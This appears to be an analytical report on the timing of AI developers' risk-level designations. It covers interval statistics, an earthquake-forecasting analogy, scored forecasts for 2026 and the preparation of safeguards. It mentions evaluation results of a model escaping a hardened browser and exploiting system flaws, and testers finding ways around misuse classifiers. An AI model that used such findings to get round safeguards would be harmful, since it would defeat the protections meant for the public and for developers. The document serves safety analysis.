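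The test also misses most real changes. Even if the rate tripled after the first gap, the chance of a nineteenfold shortening would be only 3 ÷ 22, or 14%. Not seeing such a shortening is therefore very weak evidence that the pace has stayed constant.

The intervals between designations across developers in 2025 fell from 56 days to 15, but this change is far from statistically significant. If the companies had acted independently, a shortening of at least 3.7 times would happen by chance 21% of the time. OpenAI's gaps in biology lengthened slightly, from 269 days between its framework and Medium to 308 days between Medium and High. Under a constant rate, the second gap would be at least that much longer than the first 47% of the time.

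More gaps would help, but slowly. If designations came at a constant rate, the average of two early gaps would be at least three times the average of two later ones 16% of the time. With five early and five later gaps, that would happen 5% of the time. No developer had close to ten gaps within one domain by the end of 2025.

The calculation also assumes that the analyst chose the two gaps before seeing them. There are several reasonable ways to count intervals between designations, and an analyst who tries four independent pairs of gaps has a 68% chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of finding at least one threefold shortening. The real pairs overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but an analyst who searches the record for acceleration will probably still find an example.

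### Linked companies, silent companies and uneven levels

Pooling companies gives more events. By the end of 2025, Anthropic's framework had been in place for 834 days, OpenAI's for 744 and Google DeepMind's for 593, a total of 2,171 company-days. The weapons designations of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think make three events, or one every 724 company-days. The 95% range for the mean time between events at one company is then 248 days to 9.6 years, much narrower than the range for Anthropic alone. Google later concluded that Deep Think had not reached the critical level, and leaving it out widens the range to between 300 days and about 25 years.

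But this calculation assumes independent events, and the three companies share methods, advisers and tests. If one company's designation makes the others' more likely, the three events provide less information than three independent ones would. A standard approximation for the effective number of events is n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between them. One cluster of dates isn't enough to estimate ρ, but with n = 3, a correlation of 0.5 would leave the equivalent of 1.5 independent events. A correlation of 1 would leave only one, and the range would go back to about five months to 90 years.

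The dates suggest some link between the designations. All three companies had frameworks for the last 593 days of the period, and the three designations fell within 71 of those days. Three dates scattered at random over 593 days would fall that close together only 4% of the time (3w² − 2w³, where w = 71 ÷ 593). This figure is somewhat suspect because the cluster was visible before anyone thought to test for it. But whatever the cause of the link, treating the designations as three independent events overstates the evidence.

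If an analyst counts only the developers that announced a higher level, the estimated rate will be too high, because it leaves out the time other developers went without a designation. Suppose four other companies had each had a framework for 300 days without making a designation. Including them would add 1,200 company-days and no events, raising the average from 724 company-days per event to 1,124.

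Even on its own, a company with no events provides a lower limit on the mean spacing. After 300 quiet days, the expected number of events in that time is below 3.69 with the usual confidence, so the mean spacing is at least 81 days. Under the rule that Sevilla and Erdil recommend for this case, the chance of another t quiet days after T quiet days is T ÷ (T + t), so the median wait after 300 quiet days is another 300. These estimates assume that the company would have announced a designation, so a quiet period should be treated as weaker evidence if the company tests or publishes little.

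Unfinished gaps at the companies that did make designations need the same treatment. Anthropic's only completed gap lasted 611 days, but the 223 days that followed without a higher level also count, so T is 834. Averaging only the completed gaps tends to underestimate the time between designations, because the longest gaps are the most likely to be unfinished when the count stops.

The model's most doubtful assumption is probably that every level is equally hard to reach, since the companies don't define the levels to be evenly spaced. If the next level takes c times as long on average as the last, the median forecast becomes c × T. For Anthropic at the end of 2025, the median would be 278 days if c were 1/3 and 2,502 days if c were 3.

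Anthropic estimates that effective compute grows 11.8-fold a year, which is about 62-fold in 611 days. At that pace, if the next threshold required a tenfold increase, it would take 341 days to reach, and a thousandfold increase would take 1,022 days. The definitions of the levels give no such factor, and a capability may depend on new training methods or tools as much as on compute. But if progress were steady and the thresholds were known, designations could come at predictable times, in which case the constant-rate model would treat them as more random than they are.

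### The earthquakes at Parkfield

Seismologists once had a similar choice between random and regular timing. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck near Parkfield, on the San Andreas fault in central California, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) calculated a mean interval of 21.9 years. They forecast that the next earthquake would come around January 1988, and before 1993 with 95% confidence, but it didn't come until 28 September 2004.

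The forecasters had good reasons to expect a repeat. Plate movement loads the fault at a nearly constant rate. The 1934 and 1966 earthquakes had the same epicentre and magnitude, and identical foreshocks preceded both by 17 minutes. The timing was the weak point, because the five gaps between earthquakes lasted about 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. A simple model in which the fault breaks again once it has rebuilt the strain released last time could not explain gaps of 12 and 32 years after earthquakes of similar size.

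Bakun and Lindh therefore supposed that the fault normally breaks at a fixed level of stress but can occasionally break early. They treated the 1934 earthquake as an early break, so they left it out and fitted a straight line through the other five dates. The line put the next earthquake at 1988.0, with a 95% margin of 5.2 years either way.

The forecasters were more cautious in their notes, where they called the significance of the 95% range "extremely limited" because the sample was small. Another analysis gave a 67% chance of an earthquake by the spring of 1993, while a constant-rate model gave only 31% (1 − e^(−8.2 ÷ 21.9)). Most of the confidence therefore came from assuming that the timing was regular.

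Other seismologists objected before the deadline passed. In *Criticism of some forecasts of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council*, Savage (1991) argued that a less contrived forecast would have given a chance of about 60%, plus or minus 20 points, for 1985 to 1993. In *The Parkfield prediction fallacy*, Savage (1993) added that part of the original range had already passed when Bakun and Lindh published it. A range that allowed for this would have ended in October 1991.

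Kagan (1997), in *Statistical Aspects of Parkfield Earthquake Sequence and Parkfield Prediction Experiment*, questioned whether the Parkfield earthquakes were really regular. Earthquake catalogues cover so many places that anyone who searches them for a regular sequence is likely to find one by chance. Kagan could not decisively reject a model in which the earthquakes occurred at random, and concluded that the experiment would need many decades to settle the question.

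The 2004 earthquake struck on the expected section of the fault, but 16.7 years after the central date, more than three times the stated margin. It had no foreshock, and the earthquake monitoring network CISN reported that it broke in the opposite direction from the earthquakes of 1922, 1934 and 1966. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, judged the prediction unsuccessful and considered the earthquake unsurprising under a simple random model. Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, were more open to the idea that the timing is not random, but agreed that the simple models of recurrence had failed. A nearby earthquake in 1983 may have delayed the next one at Parkfield by up to a few years, which is too short to explain the forecast's error.

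The constant-rate model would have prepared people better for a late earthquake, because its forecast was no more precise than five gaps could support. With a mean gap of 21.9 years, the model gives an 18% chance of a gap of 38 years or more. Applying the predictive rule in January 1985, with five events in the 128 years since 1857, gives a 26% chance of an earthquake by January 1993 and a median date in January 2004. That median was within a year of the actual earthquake by luck, since the middle half of the forecast ran from 1992 to 2025.

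Parkfield shows the risk of dropping an awkward date and of choosing a pattern after looking at the data. An analyst of AI designations could do either, for example by excluding Deep Think as a false alarm or by starting a count from whichever version of a framework gives the neatest interval. There may be good reasons for either choice, as there were for leaving out 1934, but with so few dates each choice can determine the result.

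The comparison with earthquakes fails in other respects. Seismologists can date an earthquake to the second, but a company decides when to make a designation and can do so well before or after a model crosses the threshold. Companies can also redefine a level. At Parkfield, roughly the same earthquake recurred under roughly constant loading, so a constant long-run rate made physical sense. Each AI level is new and harder to reach than the last, and the computing power used to reach it has been growing severalfold every year. There is therefore more reason to expect a trend in AI, even though the intervals cannot show one.

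AI developers have an advantage over seismologists because they can test their models between designations. Harris and Arrowsmith report that the instruments at Parkfield recorded nothing unusual before the 2004 earthquake, but Anthropic and OpenAI had several months' warning from tests in 2025. For a forecast a few months ahead, such test results are probably more useful than any calculation from the dates of earlier designations.

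### What one or two gaps leave unknown

A single gap gives a rough idea of the average spacing but no idea of how much gaps vary. Two gaps are enough to calculate a spread, but the result is almost useless. OpenAI's gaps of 269 and 308 days have a standard deviation of 28 days. If such gaps follow a bell curve, the 95% range for the true standard deviation runs from 12 to 880 days. At 12 days, OpenAI's designations would come at almost regular intervals, while at 880 days the average gap would be of very little use for predicting the next one.

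The similar lengths of the two gaps are only weak evidence of a regular schedule, though they suggest one, as the dates at Parkfield did. If designations came at random, at a constant average rate, two gaps would be this close in length only about 7% of the time. But one gap begins with the publication of a framework, and OpenAI redefined its levels during the other. Regularity is also only one of several patterns that would have attracted attention; acceleration, for example, would have seemed just as meaningful.

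The shape of the distribution matters for planning, and it is even harder to learn than the spread. Suppose the mean gap is 611 days. If events come at a constant rate, the chance of one in the next 30 days is about 5%, however long the company has waited. If the gaps are nearly regular, that chance is close to zero for the first year and high around day 611. A company would relax after a designation if the gaps were nearly regular, but stay ready throughout if the rate were constant. At Parkfield, five gaps were too few to distinguish these cases, so one or two gaps between AI designations are also too few.

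An analyst also cannot test a model against the one event used to fit it. A constant rate of one designation per 834 days matches Anthropic's record perfectly, and so would a regular schedule or an accelerating one with a suitable starting point. Each has at least one adjustable number and can therefore fit a single event. An analyst cannot rule any of them out until the company makes another designation or goes an improbably long time without one.

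## How well did the 2025 intervals predict the designations of 2026?

The 2025 intervals were poor predictors in cybersecurity, where most of the new designations came. OpenAI moved up two levels there between January and September 2026, and a forecast based only on its earlier dates gave a 6% chance of that. Warnings based on test results did better, though only a few months ahead, and Anthropic's chief executive had a fair idea of the timing of ASL-3 more than a year in advance. Extrapolating a measured trend should work better than any of these, but it requires knowing how far a model still is from the threshold, which developers rarely publish.

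### The new dates

| Date | Statement | Counted from | Arithmetic | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI: High in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex | High in biology, 17 July 2025 | 167 + 36 | 203 |
| 5 February 2026 | The same | Medium in cybersecurity, 25 February 2025 | 309 + 36 | 345 |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI: cannot rule out Critical in cybersecurity for Astra | High in cybersecurity, 5 February 2026 | 23 + 31 + 30 + 31 + 30 + 31 + 7 | 183 |
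| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI: Astra meets Critical | High in cybersecurity | 183 + 25 | 208 |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | High in cybersecurity | 208 + 2 | 210 |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic: meets its threshold for faster AI research | ASL-3, 22 May 2025 | 223 + 314 | 537 |

The sums for February and November begin with the days that had passed by 31 December 2025.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) designated GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. High means that a model removes obstacles to attacking at scale, by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less guarded in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

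OpenAI reached Critical in two stages. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, a model still in development. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

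By 1 September the company had stopped hedging. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws.
- OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra succeeded much more often on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two unknown flaws along the way.
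- In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath.
- It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI had for ChatGPT agent or GPT-5.3-Codex, because the testers saw the model do roughly what the threshold describes. OpenAI still had to use some judgment, since the definition requires "many" hardened systems and the examples come from only a few. This is the first time OpenAI has asserted that a model has a capability at High or above, rather than declining to rule it out.

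The best end date depends on what the interval is for. OpenAI expressed doubt in the February designation, so the closest match is the August statement, 183 days later. The 208-day interval ends when OpenAI asserted the capability, and the 210-day interval runs from one release to another, as most of the 2025 intervals do. The three lengths differ by at most 27 days. All three cover OpenAI's first completed step between two of its higher levels, in one domain and under definitions that did not change along the way, which makes this the cleanest interval so far.

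Previous designations usually came with a product launch, but OpenAI made its first statement about Astra 27 days before release, after only a few days of test results. Part of the drop from 345 days (Medium to High) to 183 may therefore reflect earlier disclosure rather than faster progress.

Anthropic's statement is harder to classify. The company made it in the prospectus for its planned public share offering, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened, and it warned in the amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Eight days later, it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and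 its expectations for future models.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, gives Anthropic's judgment that the model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

The prospectus names no particular model, so it contains no designation in the sense used so far. On that reading, Anthropic had gone 537 days since ASL-3 without another designation. It had certainly made no further designation for weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 could help a person with basic training make a known weapon but fell short of CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Mythos 5.2 also stayed below CB-2.

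Google DeepMind's 2025 alerts do not allow a similar test, because the company has since changed its levels.

### Scoring the intervals

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's framework was 744 days old, and the company had reached one rated level in cybersecurity, Medium. It reached another on 5 February 2026, 36 days later. Under the predictive rule, which uses only the time observed and the number of events, the chance of this happening by that date was 1 − (744 ÷ 780), or 4.6%. The median forecast was 14 January 2028, almost two years after the actual date.

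The table shows how the rule did on this and three other questions. All the forecasts are as of 31 December 2025.

| Event | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI reaches the next level in cybersecurity by 5 February 2026 | 5% | Happened |
| OpenAI reaches the next two levels in cybersecurity by 1 September 2026 | 6% | Happened |
| OpenAI reaches Critical in biology by 3 September 2026 | 44% | Not announced with Astra |
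| Anthropic reaches the next weapons level by 9 November 2026 | 27% | Did not happen |

The 6% forecast is the chance of at least two events in the 244 days to 1 September, calculated as (244 ÷ 988)². The forecast for biology is higher because OpenAI had already reached two levels there.

This result counts against the rule, but not decisively. Even with a well-calibrated forecast, one event in 20 should fall in the earliest 5% of the forecast distribution, and several counts were running at once. With four independent counts, the chance that at least one would end that early is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. Asking about 5 February also biases the test against the rule, because nobody would have chosen that date without knowing the outcome.

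The rule did better once the February date was included. With two events in 780 days, it put the median date for the next level at 25 December 2026 and gave a 38% chance of one by 1 September. Critical came on 1 September, 115 days before the median. However, the middle half of the forecast ran from 121 to 780 days, a range so wide that the date could easily have fallen within it.

A cruder method was more accurate for High. It assumes that every other step takes 308 days, the time OpenAI took to go from Medium to High in biology.

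| Start of the count | 308 days later | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Medium in model autonomy, 31 January 2025 | 5 December 2025 | Still below High on 5 February 2026, 62 days after the forecast date |
| Medium in cybersecurity, 25 February 2025 | 30 December 2025 | High on 5 February 2026, 37 days after |
| High in biology, 17 July 2025 | 21 May 2026 | No Critical designation announced with Astra on 3 September, 105 days after |
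| High in cybersecurity, 5 February 2026 | 10 December 2026 | Critical on 1 September, 100 days before |

Launch dates alone could account for an error of 37 days. But cybersecurity reached Critical first, whereas a forecaster who trusted the 308-day interval because the error was small would have expected biology to reach it by May and cybersecurity in December. The method assumes that the steps are equal in size and that progress is equally fast in every domain, and there was never much reason to believe either.

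OpenAI's gaps in cybersecurity shortened from 345 days to 208. If levels came at a constant average rate, the second gap would be shorter by at least that proportion 38% of the time. The drop is larger when biology and cybersecurity are combined. The first High designation came 577 days after the framework, High in cybersecurity came 203 days later, and Critical came 208 days after that. The first gap is 2.8 times the average of the other two, but at a constant rate a ratio at least that large would still occur about 17% of the time. The dates are therefore what one would expect if progress had sped up, but they would not be surprising if it hadn't.

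The new designations narrowed the range for the mean spacing. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's single High designation in 744 days was compatible with a mean spacing between 134 days and about 80 years. Three designations at High or above in 988 days give a range of 113 days to 4.4 years. Almost all of the improvement comes from the lower upper limit, and few people had expected spacings near 80 years.

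### Warnings from test results

OpenAI had much better information than the dates of its past designations. It wrote in the November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it expected models to cross the High threshold in cybersecurity "in the near future". In December it explained that its models' score on capture-the-flag hacking challenges had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. It would therefore plan as if each new model could reach High. The designation came about two months later, when the interval rule gave it a 5% chance.

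Other warnings from 2025 and 2026 can be checked in the same way.

| Warning | Date | What followed | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic expects future models to approach or cross CBRN-3 soon | 24 February 2025 | ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 | 87 days |
| OpenAI's models are on the cusp of High in biology | 25 February 2025 | High for ChatGPT agent | 142 days |
| A Gemini revision might reach Cyber Uplift 1 in the next few months | 28 April 2025 (probable) | Gemini 3 Pro still below it on 18 November | More than 204 days |
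| OpenAI expects High in cybersecurity in the near future | November 2025 | High for GPT-5.3-Codex | About 11 weeks |
| OpenAI cannot rule out Critical in cybersecurity | 7 August 2026 | Critical for Astra | 25 days |

Four of the five warnings were followed by a designation within five months. The August warning is almost part of the designation that followed it, but excluding it still leaves a good record of three out of four. If designations came at random, every 308 days on average, only 37% of 142-day periods would contain one.

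However, these warnings are not independent forecasts, because the company that issues one also decides whether to make the designation. It knows which models it is about to release and how cautious it intends to be. After telling the public that High is near, it may also find it awkward to declare the next model safe. The useful exception is Google, which said only that a later version "might" reach the level, and Gemini 3 Pro did not.

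The scores that prompted OpenAI's December warning also had little to do with the timing of the designation. OpenAI had concluded from a study of past incidents that causing severe harm takes three skills: finding advanced flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to repeat attacks or avoid detection. It tested each skill with a separate benchmark and would consider a model for High only if it passed all three.

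OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* had found GPT-5.2-Codex very capable but below High, and the later card explains that the model was not consistent enough. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three tests, but it only matched GPT-5.2-Codex on the capture-the-flag challenges. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reliably exploit flaws in web applications, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102.

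When a level requires several skills, a model reaches it only once the slowest skill to develop is good enough. By the end, that skill was not capture-the-flag, so extrapolating capture-the-flag scores was the wrong way to predict the designation. A straight line through the scores of 27% and 76% rises about 16 points a month and reaches 100% in early January, roughly a month before the designation. The dates are close, but OpenAI never said that High meant a perfect score, and the actual scores had stopped rising by January.

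### Distance divided by speed

The general form of this method is simple:

time to the threshold = distance to the threshold ÷ rate of progress.

If a model's ability is now A and ability doubles every d months, the threshold B is log₂(B ÷ A) doublings away, or d × log₂(B ÷ A) months.

The most widely used measure of how fast models are improving is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. The time horizon of public models rose from about one hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours by November 2026. Those two points would give a doubling time of 4.2 months (20 ÷ log₂ 27), but they are not strictly comparable because the newer figure comes from different, harder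 tasks.

Suppose a dangerous capability appeared at a known time horizon. Starting from 27 hours, the forecast would be:

| Imagined threshold | Doublings needed | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at 4.2 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 1.9 | 6.8 months | 7.9 months |
| 1,000 hours | 5.2 | 18.8 months | 21.9 months |
| 10,000 hours | 8.5 | 30.7 months | 35.8 months |

Choosing between the two doubling times changes the middle forecast by about three months, while a tenfold error in the position of the threshold changes it by a year. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the distance to the threshold rather than the doubling time.

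For nearly all their thresholds, developers do not say what score or time horizon a model would have to reach. OpenAI comes closest with its indicative scores, such as 36.4% on one set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, which is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. But a model can pass every such mark without reaching the level. OpenAI says that excelling on all three of its cybersecurity tests is "necessary but not sufficient" for High, so the scores show at best the minimum distance between a model and the level.

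Tests also stop measuring progress once a model gets a perfect score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so OpenAI already needed a new test to measure how far a later model had advanced. A forecaster who switches tests has to start a new trend line with a single point. A test may also be relevant to some risks but not others. A model that handles longer software projects is probably better at hacking but may be little better at helping a beginner grow cells.

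### The threshold with a number in it

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is an exception because it includes a figure. Under the policy in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one year. It compares progress with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained pace it had seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress further. A single model could also meet the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was not close to doing this, and Mythos 5.2 did not seem close either.

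Anthropic wrote in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it gave a central estimate of just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the company also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2.

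METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the researchers who worked on the question at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. If the models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, the announcement of 10 November came at least 118 days after the crossing.

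A factor of 1.97 is within 2% of the target, but nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. METR also investigated Anthropic's progress up to October, and most of its team concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. One input was an index of many benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. The confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about task difficulty.

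AP (2026) reported this as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, which is fair but omits two limits. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, the type that a test can grade, and it is unclear how far the gains extend to open-ended research. The size of the increase also depends on the baseline. Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. Its policy uses the fastest earlier period for comparison, so a doubling by METR's measure might not meet the policy's definition of a doubling.

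The cause is also uncertain. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute and gave what it called a subjective estimate that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

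Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep information from competitors. The redacted material includes forecasts for future models, and Anthropic based its November determination partly on what it expected of such models.

Even the basic trend looks different when unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump in capabilities at the first Mythos model and progress at the old pace otherwise. The internal models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. A forecaster who relies on public releases therefore notices an acceleration late, and the company itself may notice it only after the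 research is done.

METR could not determine whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July, even with an exact target, access to private data and an eleven-week review. Crossings of thresholds defined only in words are unlikely to be easier to date.

### What insiders and forecasters expected

Amodei made the earliest forecasts of Anthropic's levels. In November 2023, he expected ASL-3 to become a real constraint within a year or two, and Anthropic activated it about 19 months later. In April 2024, he told the journalist Ezra Klein that ASL-3 could easily come that year or the next, and ASL-4 at any time from 2025 to 2028.

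The forecasts for ASL-3 were right, and they were made before there was any interval to calculate from. The forecast for ASL-4 was wide enough to be fairly safe, but we may never be able to score it, since Anthropic no longer defines future levels as ASLs. If the November determination counts as the equivalent, it fell inside the window. The question is still open for weapons. Amodei also had some influence over the outcome, as one of the two people who decide on Anthropic's designations.

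Informed outsiders were less accurate about the pace of research in 2026. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in pace, AI alone produced a speedup of about 1.8 times, well above Greenblatt's range. Someone who expected so little speedup in January would have placed Anthropic's research threshold much further away than it turned out to be.

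On 6 November, four days before Anthropic announced its determination, Cotra (2026) used METR's findings and the wording of the policy to argue, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation and had not seen the redacted evidence. The argument was a good reading of a published rule. It compared the latest measurements with the definition and did not use the dates of earlier designations.

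Forecasts for 2027 and after are bolder. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal figures that Claude would lead the company's research in mid-2027, and that near full automation is plausible by the end of that year. Both forecasts depend on a recent trend continuing well beyond the data, and neither includes a date for a developer's designation.

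After the November filing, the forecasting service FutureSearch gave a 78% chance that Anthropic would formally reach a next-tier level before 21 May 2027. To qualify, Anthropic must either state publicly that a model has crossed its next threshold for weapons, cyberattacks or AI research, or activate equivalent safeguards. FutureSearch does not count the prospectus, because it names no model.

The interval rule gives a very different result, a 14% chance of another higher designation in the 192 days from 10 November to 21 May. On 10 November Anthropic's scale was 1,148 days old and ASL-3 was its only higher designation, so the chance is 1 − (1,148 ÷ 1,340). Counting the prospectus as a second event raises the chance to 27%.

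FutureSearch's figure is higher mainly because of Anthropic's calendar. Anthropic aims to have comprehensive monitoring of its AI development by 1 January 2027, and its next risk report is due around February. FutureSearch considers an announcement of new safeguards the most likely route to a "yes", and a model that crosses the weapons or cyber threshold a less likely one. It sees delays and wording as the main risks to its forecast, since Anthropic might describe the same measures as a policy update without mentioning a level.

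## Did the intervals leave enough time to prepare safeguards?

Developers had enough time to prepare safeguards for the levels they reached in 2025, mainly because they had begun work well before a model needed the safeguards. Anthropic worked on ASL-3 for at least 611 days. OpenAI later moved from High to Critical in cybersecurity in 208 days, and it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. Whether an interval is long enough depends on how much of the work a developer has done before the interval begins.

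### Anthropic's preparation for ASL-3

The ASL-3 standard that applied to Claude Opus 4 required protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. For misuse, Anthropic had to build several layers of defence, show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get consistent help with weapons, and fix newly discovered weaknesses quickly. For theft, it needed access controls, monitoring, plans for audits, and roughly 5–10% of its staff in security work.

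Anthropic's documents show the work in progress at several points:

- On 19 September 2023, in its first policy, Anthropic stated that it was already preparing the ASL-3 measures and had started on the security ones.
- On 20 May 2024, 367 days before the launch of Opus 4, Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reported that about 8% of employees worked in areas related to security. ASL-3 security would require changes to every aspect of employees' daily work. The classifiers meant to catch misuse were still a research project.
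- On 15 October 2024, 219 days before the launch, Anthropic published its plans. Many of the security measures were in place, but it was still building the misuse protections.
- After 24 February 2025, at most 87 days before the launch, Anthropic paid outside testers to attack the new classifiers while they guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model that did not need them.

By the launch, Anthropic had added more than 100 security controls. For example, an employee who needed access to model weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expired. Anthropic had also begun to limit how fast data could leave its secure systems. Because weights are very large files, this limit would slow a thief down and give Anthropic a better chance of noticing the theft.

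Anthropic took 611 days but may have needed far fewer. For most of that period it had no ASL-3 model to protect, and the documents do not show how fast it could have worked in an emergency. But 87 days would almost certainly have been too few to build the safeguards from nothing, since the classifiers alone had been in development for at least nine months before the February warning.

Anthropic may also not have finished everything it first intended. In November 2023, Amodei said that an ASL-3 model on sale must never produce dangerous weapons information, even when world experts tried to extract it, and that this would take research breakthroughs. The 2025 standard required only that realistic attackers be highly unlikely to succeed consistently. Testers found a few potentially effective ways around the classifiers, which Anthropic then fixed. Eight days before the launch, the company also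 excluded more kinds of insider from the attackers it had to withstand.

At the launch, 5.2% of Anthropic's staff worked in security, just above the minimum. The share had been about 8% a year earlier, when Anthropic expected it to grow. The number of security staff may still have risen as the company grew, and the two figures may not count the same jobs. However, Anthropic met its deadline partly because it had relaxed the standard, and Anthropic itself decided whether it had met that standard.

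### The promise to define ASL-4

In 2023, Anthropic promised to describe the ASL-4 capabilities, and the tests that would warn of them, before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It aimed never to reach one level without knowing what the next would require. Amodei told the 2023 summit that ASL-4 must be "rigorously defined" by the time the company reached ASL-3, and Anthropic repeated the substance of the commitment in May 2024.

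In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests one level ahead. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not naturally fall into discrete levels, so defining the tests that way would add unnecessary complexity. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it adopted stronger safeguards.

On the day of the launch, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) argued in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had released a model under ASL-3 without meeting the condition it had set for itself. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. After publication, the company added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise also covered the warning tests, which the current policy did not include.

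Some critics claimed that Anthropic had not defined ASL-4 at all. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy specified the thresholds and that the company had tested Opus 4 against them before release. At least one critic then withdrew the claim and apologised. The employee was right about CBRN-4, the threshold for substantial help to a state weapons programme, but the other threshold the employee named, for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, required only ASL-3 security.

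Lovely's narrower charge holds up. Anthropic had written down what would put a model at ASL-4 and had checked Opus 4 against those criteria, which achieved a large part of the promise's purpose. But it had not published the warning tests in its policy, and it removed the promise shortly before it would have had to fulfill it. Anthropic described the change in the policy's changelog but did not highlight it in its main version history.

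The more serious gap for preparation was in the safeguards. The 2025 policy stated that ASL-4 security would protect weights against theft by states, and left the rest to a future update. Anthropic had not published that update by February 2026, when it stopped defining future levels as ASLs. Even the 2023 promise might not have closed this gap, because its detailed wording covered capabilities and tests, not safeguards. The 2025 policy required Anthropic to describe the safeguards for a threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. Anthropic could therefore wait until the end of the interval to describe them, which would leave little time to build them.

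### Biology safeguards at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI gave specific notice of its first High designation on 18 June 2025, when it announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology. It launched ChatGPT agent, the first system to receive that designation, 29 days later.

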